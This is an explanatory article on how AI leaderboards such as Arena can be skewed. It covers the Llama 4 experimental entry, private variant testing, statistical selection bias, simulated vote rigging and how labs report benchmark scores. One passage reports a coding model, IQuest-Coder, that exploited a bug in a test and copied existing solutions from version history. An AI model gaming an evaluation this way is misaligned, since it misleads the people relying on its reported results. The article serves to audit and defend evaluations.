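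Credit ratings also had legal force. Regulations barred many investors from holding bonds rated below investment grade, so a good rating was valuable even to an issuer whose investors didn't believe it. No comparable rule makes companies buy highly ranked AI models, so labs should have less to gain from an inflated rank. But ratings can matter without legal backing. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) studies the first ratings of corporate securities, which John Moody published in 1909. These ratings had no regulatory role, and public information largely explained them. Even so, when a railroad bond's rating was lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning investors paid less for it.

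AI evaluators should get feedback sooner than bond raters, because a buyer can try a model the day it is released. But a default is clear evidence against a bond's AAA rating, while no comparable event shows that a model ranked first on Arena deserved fifth place. People who disagree with the ranking may have different tastes from the people who voted.

Arena also has little direct competition. The Next Web reported that Yupp, the only other startup that ranked models by crowd votes, shut down in March 2026. If Becker and Milbourn's explanation applies, a dominant Arena has more future profit to lose if it damages its reputation. Labs can still choose among other kinds of rankings and advertise the one that favours them.

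No study appears to have shown that labs rank higher on Arena because they pay it. Anthropic, which The Information did not name as a customer, held the top five places in July 2026, which suggests that customers don't always rank highest. But the list of customers was incomplete, and Anthropic may have had the best models.

The test that Jiang and colleagues used for S&P would be more convincing. Researchers could compare each lab's position on Arena with its position in a ranking it doesn't pay for, before and after the lab became an Arena customer. If customers rose on Arena but not in the other ranking, payment might be the cause. But the paid analysis could also have helped them tune their models to Arena's voters, so researchers would also need the voting records to distinguish this from favouritism. For either test, Arena would have to disclose its customers and when each began paying.

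## Audits of the Arena leaderboard and the Llama 4 case

Outsiders can't yet test whether Arena's customers rank higher, but they have examined the leaderboard in other ways. Most of what they know dates from the spring of 2025. That April, Meta took second place with a model that the public couldn't use. Soon afterwards, a group led by researchers at Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks, published an audit of how labs test models privately on Arena. Arena disputed much of the audit, and simple statistics can settle part of the dispute.

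### Second place for an experimental model

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, credited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. Readers who noticed the word "experimental" could not have told from it how differently this version would answer from the public one.

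AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that a Meta executive denied manipulating benchmark scores. On 8 April, Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to test the public version and tighten its rules.

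Within days, the public version of Maverick was ranked separately, in 32nd place. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

The experimental version's score was probably a fair record of what voters liked. It misled people because they took it as a rating of the model they could use. Arena shares the blame. It later said it had always published results only for publicly available models, and by that rule the experimental version should not have had a rank.

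Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* from January 2026. His claim goes beyond the Arena entry, but he is not an ideal witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama and was leaving to start a company that takes a different approach.

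If LeCun is right, the episode harmed the people responsible far more than second place helped them. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. Outside Meta, one of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed about leaderboards brought up the Llama 4 case.

### Adjusting the score for style

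Arena has a partial defence against models that win votes by their presentation, called style control. It adds a term to the formula that turns votes into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B + c·d)/400))

Here d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and c is the number of points each unit of this difference is worth. The computer estimates c and the models' scores together from the votes. Suppose voters choosing between equally good models pick the longer answer 54% of the time. That preference is worth about 28 points, which style control attributes to length instead of to the model that wrote more.

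The method can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure. It can also overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by explaining more. The size of style's effect also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena found that style had a different effect in its ranking of models that search the web, and returned to unadjusted scores there while it studied the difference.

Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias before it counted the votes.

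### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere stood to gain if Arena's rules became less favourable to its larger rivals. The researchers disclose this and explain that the study began after they noticed, in late 2024, that one of Cohere's open models was appearing in few battles. When they asked Arena about it, they learned that some labs were privately testing several variants.

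To count these variants, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March alone and 10 from Google over the three months. Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs.

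Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate. The period also included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta was probably testing more than usual. Singh and colleagues had no access to the variants' scores, so they couldn't show that Meta had entered the highest-scoring one.

In a point-by-point reply, Arena did not dispute the count of 27, but it denied having an unstated policy favouring certain labs. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any lab could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI or OpenAI.

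Arena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that labs could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier version had not. A small lab could have read the published rules without learning that its rivals were testing dozens of variants. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, it benefited only the labs that knew about it and had many variants to test.

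### How much luck adds to the best score

Singh and colleagues argue that a lab can raise its Arena score by testing several variants of a model privately and choosing which results to disclose. If the variants are equally good, any difference between their scores is luck, and the best of two will score, on average, 0.56 standard errors above its true value. The average excess is about 2.0 standard errors for 27 variants and 2.25 for 50, so nearly doubling the number of tests adds little.

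The standard error of a model's score depends on the number of votes. When two models are evenly matched, each vote is like a coin toss, so after n votes the share won has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near an even match, winning one more vote in every 100 raises a model's score by about 7 points. The standard error of the score is therefore about 347/√n points, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

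| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Average excess, best of 27 | Average excess, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| 30,000 | 2.0 points | 4 points | 4.5 points |

Arena's simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 because it ignores ties, which make the results less variable. If a third of the votes were ties, the figure would be about 12. Arena's number is about right for 3,000 votes, which Arena treats as the minimum in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. But Arena's April 2026 policy lets a lab see a variant's result after as few as 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high, twice the gap between third and tenth place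 on 22 November 2026.

Arena also answered that the bias disappears as new visitors vote. If it pools the old votes with the new ones, the bias shrinks in proportion:

remaining bias = original bias × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

A variant chosen from 27 after 3,000 votes starts about 13 points too high. The excess falls to about 8 points after 5,000 total votes and to just over 1 after 30,000. This supports Arena's claim about the long run, but the score is least accurate around the launch, when journalists are most likely to report it.

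Arena could remove this bias immediately by counting only votes cast after the lab had made its choice. The ranking would have a wider margin of error at first, or the model would have to wait longer for a place. Arena's software can evidently do this, since in July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

#### The same model entered twice

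Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck on the real leaderboard by entering Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice under different code names, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence that the models differed. This is correct, but nobody had claimed that they did. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. A lab that could publish only the higher score would still have gained places without improving its model. The experiment shows that this can happen, but the formula gives a better estimate of the average gain.

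### Choosing among variants that really differ

Labs usually test candidates with different training, some of which voters will actually prefer, and have little reason to test 27 copies of the same model. Singh and colleagues simulated testing candidates that differ in this way, and their revised paper reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. One of its summaries still reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10, apparently left over from an earlier version.

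Arena objected that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, a spread the researchers had chosen themselves. The objection is sound. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points in their scores, and a gain of 100 from 10 implies about 65. The second spread seems too large for the final candidates of a single model.

Most of the gain in such a simulation comes from real differences between the variants. If the scores have a standard deviation of 27 points and each variant has 3,000 votes, chance accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The winner would then score about 50 points above the average variant. About 47 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters, and only the other 3 would disappear with fresh votes. Arena considers the 47 points legitimate, because helping labs find their best model is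 part of a benchmark's job. Arena, then called LMArena, made a similar point in its launch post as a company, writing that private tests help developers "learn about what to release publicly".

This defence works if the model that wins on Arena is also the best one for users and the lab releases it. Meta's experimental version of Maverick won votes, but Meta released a different version. Even when a lab releases the winner, the lab may have given up some quality that voters can't judge in a short comparison.

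In their other experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both final candidates for release. Both had done well in Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. On Arena, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the answers. A lab that looked only at Arena would have easily chosen the higher-scoring version.

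Private testing also makes comparisons between labs less fair. Suppose two labs develop equally good families of models, but one tests 20 variants on Arena while the other picks one without such tests. The first lab would on average rank higher, even after enough fresh votes to remove the effect of luck. Voters would prefer its entry, but the gap would reflect access to Arena's voters as well as skill at building models. Limiting labs to fewer variants would reduce this advantage.

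### Prompts as training data

Private tests also give labs data, because a lab can keep the text of any visitor's request that Arena sends to a model on the lab's own servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of requests sent to models on Arena and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Labs that test more variants collect more text. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

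Arena objected to the audit's earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that open models' share was 40.9%. Arena's figure also counted open-weight models, such as Llama. The audit's revised text gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 38.6% when open-weight models are included, which is close to Arena's number.

Arena also shows some models more often than others. On the busiest day in the sample, one model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It corrects the scores for this by reweighting the votes, but labs whose models appear more often still get more data.

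To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' training examples. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark that Arena's researchers had assembled from difficult user requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

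| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the improvement came with the first 30%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit was specific to Arena. That is plausible, but MMLU is a weak test of it because a model can become much better at answering ordinary requests without learning more chemistry or law.

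Arena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena, because it uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of live requests and human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is across existing models, and training on Arena's data could weaken it, so a gain on ArenaHard might not carry over to Arena. The experiment is good evidence that Arena's data help a model answer prompts like Arena's. It can't show how many points a lab would gain on the leaderboard, and it doesn't show that any lab trained its models this way.

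Some live prompts also repeat from one month to the next. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A lab that kept one month's prompts would therefore already have some of the next month's. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that limits how often it counts the most common prompts, and the filter now discards about a tenth of all votes.

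### Models that stopped appearing

Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut another 205 to almost no battles without announcing it. Removal affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as more of the open models being old or weak.

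Removing a model can distort its score because users' requests change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but was removed in 2023, its score would barely reflect that.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of removing a model, using four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind of task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the battles shifted from the first kind to the second, removing the weaker-looking model halfway through changed the final order. The simulation shows how removals can distort a ranking, but its win rates are too extreme to show how much removals distorted Arena's. The distortion should also mostly affect old models, which few buyers are comparing.

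In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena would record them in a public list from 15 June 2025.

### What Arena's rules now allow

The audit made five recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted one. The table compares the recommendations with the latest version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current policy |
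|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the lab |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Labs may test multiple variants, with no stated maximum |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models, with no quotas |
| Choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
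| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary in September 2025. It had first proposed applying the label only if a lab tested more than 10 models in parallel, and removing it after 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it adopted covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed to remove the label. A score marked preliminary still appears in the ranking, so a lab can advertise it.

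Arena's rules written after Llama 4 deal more firmly with two models sharing one name. A lab can have a model ranked shortly before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The lab must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept its second place, but it could still have tested 27 variants privately.

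In its 2025 policy, Arena said that from 1 July it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, it promises to share only "portions" of the data. Even a complete set of public votes would not show how the losing variants had scored, so outsiders can't calculate how much any particular lab gained by choosing among its variants.

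### Later audits

Researchers in 2026 studied selection mostly on fixed benchmarks, where more of the data are public. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) asked how many hidden variants a lab could test before its published lead stopped being evidence of a better model. They used Meta's 27 variants as their reference case.

How much luck can raise the best score depends on how alike the variants are. Variants of one model often get the same test questions right and wrong, so their scores rise and fall together, and testing more of them raises the best score less than testing independent models would. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. Arena should be near the upper end of that range, because different visitors judge each variant on different requests. With 3,000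 votes for each model, a lead over a rival would normally need to be about 15 points to count as good evidence that the model is better. If the lab had picked its entry from 27 variants, the lead would need to be about 24 points.

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models on six fixed benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 were too small to be convincing even if there were no hidden variants. The top model's lead passed the ordinary test, but it would fail if the lab had chosen the model from 27 variants, unless those variants were very similar. About two thirds of the organizations that submitted models had publicly entered at least two, and 3% had entered 27 or more.

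When many models compete for first place, luck can inflate the top score even without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task test of software repair where two of 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. Their score was probably about 0.9 percentage points too high, and the typical new record on that benchmark in 2025 beat the old one by only 0.8 points. Arena ranks more than 400 models, so banning private variants would not entirely remove luck from its top scores.

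No later study appears to have repeated the count of private variants on Arena, so outsiders don't know whether 27 variants is still unusual. Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard's operator could ask each lab how many candidates it considered and publish how well the lab's lead holds up. Arena labels every anonymous variant separately and sends the results to the lab that made it, so it could publish a count beside each score without asking the labs.

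## Controlled tests of how few votes change a ranking

Testing many private variants on Arena is within its rules, but voting dishonestly is not, and anyone with a web browser could cast dishonest votes. Researchers have studied this risk mostly offline, by changing some votes in a published record of real votes and recalculating the ranking. Some studies measure fragility, meaning that a handful of votes decides which model comes first, even if every voter was honest. Others simulate manipulation, in which someone casts votes to move the ranking. Fragility makes manipulation easier, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried it.

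### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking's leader. Because testing every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check the result. In an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes was enough for OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview to lose first place to GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version.

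Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have extra influence because each vote moves a score in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. A loss lowers a model's score almost twice as much when its predicted chance of winning was 95% as when the match was even. GPT-4-1106-preview had more comparisons than any other model in the record, so removing two losses should still have raised its score by less than a point, but it was practically tied with the model it overtook.

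The researchers ran the same check on other voting platforms and, for comparison, on basketball results.

| Record | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
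| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

A fragile first place mainly shows that the leaders are close. It doesn't mean that the data are bad, since nobody doubts who won the 17 basketball games. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. That may be right, but MT-bench compared only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead.

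*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tested adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena record, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. Its method needed five removals to change the leader, while another method needed only two, so such counts depend on the search method and may overstate the true minimum. Random changes to as many as 30 votes barely affected the order. Moving a lower-ranked model ahead by more than the margins of error took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as just moving it ahead. Readers who treat overlapping margins as ties are therefore much better protected than readers who look only at the order.

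### Careless and undecided voters

Some voters may click without reading the answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in the same Arena record with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. One rose five places, one fell five and the third did not move.

Random votes should narrow the gaps between models but leave their order roughly unchanged. If a tenth of all votes are random, a model that would otherwise win 64% of votes wins about 62.6%, and its 100-point lead shrinks to about 90. The five-place moves were therefore probably luck, made larger by the closeness of the models' scores and the small number of votes for each model. Dishonest votes don't cancel out. When 10% of votes favoured a chosen model instead, all three models rose by at least four places.

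Nobody knows what share of Arena's voters are careless, and it would be hard to find out because careless votes look much like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A site that threw out everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore lose many conscientious voters.

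### Why dishonest votes can work

A model's wording and layout can identify it even when its name is hidden. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), a different group that worked with Arena's developers, trained simple classifiers to recognize a model from the words in its answers. For most of the 22 models they tried, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time on the most revealing kinds of prompt. Arena discards votes if an answer gives away the model's name, but this doesn't prevent identification by wording or layout. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) raises the same problem for leaderboards that rank image generators.

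Voting only for one recognized model is slow, because if 427 models were shown equally often, each would appear in about one battle in 214. But votes between other models also affect its score, since Arena fits all the scores together. If model A often beats model B, a vote that raises B's score makes A's wins over B count for more, so A's score rises slightly too. Scores near the top are so close that a slight rise can move a model up several places.

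### How many votes the simulated attacks needed

Huang, Nasr and colleagues used a record of about 1.7 million Arena votes to simulate an attacker. The attacker recognized the target model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be present. Moving the second-placed model into first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model there took 3,127. These moves required 45,000 and 206,000 battles, which are better measures of the effort because the attacker didn't vote in many of them. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The last of 129 models climbed four places with 381 votes.

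Min and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used a record of the same size but let the attacker vote in every battle. With 20,000 new votes, middling and weak models rose by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only in the target model's battles. The paper's summary mentions hundreds of votes, but its main results use 20,000. When the attacker could identify the models in only half of the battles, one test model's gain fell to between 4 and 6 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time made little difference.

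*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a record of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes, and the largest gain with 10,000 votes was 20 places.

| Simulated move | Battles or votes needed | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first (Huang, Nasr and colleagues) | 45,000 | 2.6% |
| Fifth to first (Huang, Nasr and colleagues) | 206,000 | 12% |
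| About 10 places, middling and weak models (Min and colleagues) | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| Two or three places (Fleisig and colleagues) | Under 2,000 | Under 2% |

The three studies roughly agree when the number of votes needed is measured as a share of the record. Fleisig and colleagues also found that this number grows about in proportion to the size of the record. At 2%, a small move would take about 180,000 battles on Arena's text ranking, which has 9.2 million votes, and about 2,000 on a specialist ranking with 100,000 votes, roughly the size of Arena's code and search rankings. These figures are rough because today's models are more numerous and more closely ranked than those in the old records.

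New models are an exception. A model's score is easiest to move around its launch, mainly because it has few votes then. When models are almost evenly matched, about 80 undeserved wins would add 7 points to the score of a model with 4,000 votes, while a model with 40,000 would need about 800. Arena also shows new models more often. When Zhao and colleagues sent 100 queries to the site in October 2024, a fifth of the answers came from two models that their developer released two days later.

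#### Honest votes on chosen questions

An attacker can raise a model's rank while voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues simulated voters who always picked the better answer but asked only the kind of question that suited their favourite. Models rose by up to 15 places, in one case through prompts in Hungarian. The same thing could happen without an attack if a site became popular in one country, and no one could tell the difference from the votes alone.

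The study's other new method manipulates the leaderboard's entries instead of its votes. It adds copies of an unrelated model that the target usually beats and its rivals don't, and it also moved models by up to 15 places. Combining this method with chosen questions raised one model 45 places, the largest rise in the study. That was an extreme case, since the combination moved only 9 of the 55 models by more than 10 places, while dishonest voting moved 23 that far.

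### What defences stop, and what they cost honest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that attacking a site without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. They doubt that any site could stop a rich attacker, who could hire people to vote, so they judge defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack.

Logins and rate limits work together. If each account could take part in only 50 battles, an attacker who needed 45,000 would have to obtain 900 accounts. Most honest voters already have an email address or social media profile, so logging in would not burden them. But people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the ranking measures. A tight rate limit would also restrict the most active honest users. The researchers suggest the median user's activity as a possible limit, which would restrict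 about half of all users. They inferred these effects from a cost model and did not test the measures on real voters.

If a leaderboard refused to count repeated prompts, an attacker would have to pay about $2.20 for each new prompt, or about $99,000 for 45,000 battles. The rule would also discard the votes of honest people who ask common questions.

Anomaly detection looks for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern. In the simulations, it caught attackers who voted at random in battles without their target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. The test's threshold would wrongly flag about one honest voter in 100. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tried to catch the more careful attackers by adding random errors to the published scores, so that anyone who copied the ranking would copy the errors too. Larger errors caught more attackers but also put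 more models in the wrong order, which is a serious problem for a leaderboard whose top models are a few points apart.

Min and colleagues tested simpler rules. Suspending accounts that kept pressing the same button removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. But an attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time mostly escaped the statistical test and kept more than 85% of the gain. The researchers also tried discarding any vote against a model that the formula gave at least a 70% chance of winning. The best attacks still gained six or seven places, down from about ten. This filter would seriously distort an honest ranking, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time. It would also have discarded upset votes like the two that decided first place in the GPT-4 record, whoever cast them.

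None of these checks would catch honest votes on chosen questions. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one language could not dominate the ranking. They also tested a defense against copied models, a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

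### Looking for a real case

These simulations show how dishonest votes could change a ranking if the site counted them. They don't show how many would get past Arena's filters, or whether anyone has tried. The closest thing to a live test was run by Zhao and colleagues, whose computer program sent 100 queries, got past the site's bot checks and submitted votes. It voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena may have discarded the votes afterwards, so the test doesn't show that they counted.

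Arena said in a note published with the January 2025 study that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because Arena would not have noticed a successful attack. An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged Arena votes to win bets on the ranking. Arena disputed the claim, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

The closest to a confirmed case comes from robotics. *RoboArena* ranks the software that controls robots, using evaluations by a network of contributors. In June 2026 one of its maintainers reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation", quoted in Pertsch (2026), *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*. Members of the robotics community had spotted part of it, and the maintainers took steps to protect the ranking. It is unclear from the statement whether anyone had rigged votes.

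At the time of the January 2025 study, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot check. Its April 2026 policy says Arena may adjust how often it shows each model for the sake of "leaderboard integrity", but doesn't mention any of these defences. Arena may have good reason to keep the details private, since knowing how a filter works makes it easier to avoid. It could still let outside researchers cast marked test votes on the live site. Arena would then delete those votes before they reached the ranking and publish the share its filters had caught.

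## How labs select and report benchmark scores

A lab can make its model look good on benchmarks without anyone's votes, because it writes the launch announcement itself. It chooses which benchmarks to mention, which rivals to include and which settings to use.

### What labs publish at launch

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 11 major AI developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Developers also presented the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities. Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks work less as standard measures than as "flexible narrative devices" that help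 market a model.

The count shows that two launch posts often have few scores in common, but not why. A lab may drop a benchmark because its new model did badly on it, or because every recent model scores near the maximum. A company with a specialist model may need tests that nobody else uses. Outsiders would need the unpublished results to tell these cases apart.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks to audit from the main results tables in five release reports from different labs, keeping only those that at least two reports cite. This partly corrects for selective reporting by removing tests that only one lab chose to show, but it also favours the tests that labs have the most reason to target.

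Some launch scores come from tests that only the lab can run. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no scores for other labs' models and did not describe the benchmark's contents. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also published results from internal tests.

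Scores also depend on settings, because many models can spend more or less effort on a task. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for about ten times as much. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27 per task. A chart of only each model's best score would show the two almost level and omit that Claude Opus 5.5 cost eight times as much.

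Labs don't always describe their tests well enough for others to repeat them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently. The study identified example questions and testing conditions as details that the whole industry reported poorly.

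### Whether outsiders get the same scores

Labs themselves report most benchmark scores for leading models, and independent checks follow weeks to months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). By then most of the launch coverage is over. The Decoder describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that attracted a lot of attention in its first days, before it emerged that the model had exploited a bug in the test and copied existing solutions from the projects' version history.

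When outsiders do check published scores, they mostly get similar results. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one model from each of eight developers. The published score was higher than Epoch's for six models, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points, and lower for two. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for the public version of Llama 4 Maverick. The controversy on Arena involved a separate, experimental version.

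Each of these comparisons could miss a small exaggeration, because Epoch AI's own scores had standard errors of two to three points. Pooling the seven developers that published their own score reduces the standard error to about 1 point. On average, their published scores were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. That is compatible with anything from no inflation to about 3 points of it, but not with widespread invention of results.

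The check covers only one benchmark, and it can't detect selective reporting. The eighth developer, Mistral, had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Mistral's model had the lowest score of the eight, but it was also the oldest, so the omission may have had nothing to do with the low score.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

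For about eighteen months, most leading labs reported scores on the same coding benchmark, SWE-bench. Released in 2023, it uses real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives one of these, along with the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. The model's change passes if the updated code passes tests hidden from the model.

Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the 500 problems they kept as a more reliable measure. Scores on this set soon became standard in launch announcements. Ganhotra writes that the trade press treated them as proof that a model was ready for business use, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark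 scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to find out whether the models or the tests were responsible. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

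Many of the faulty tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Others tested for extra features. In one case, the description covered a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

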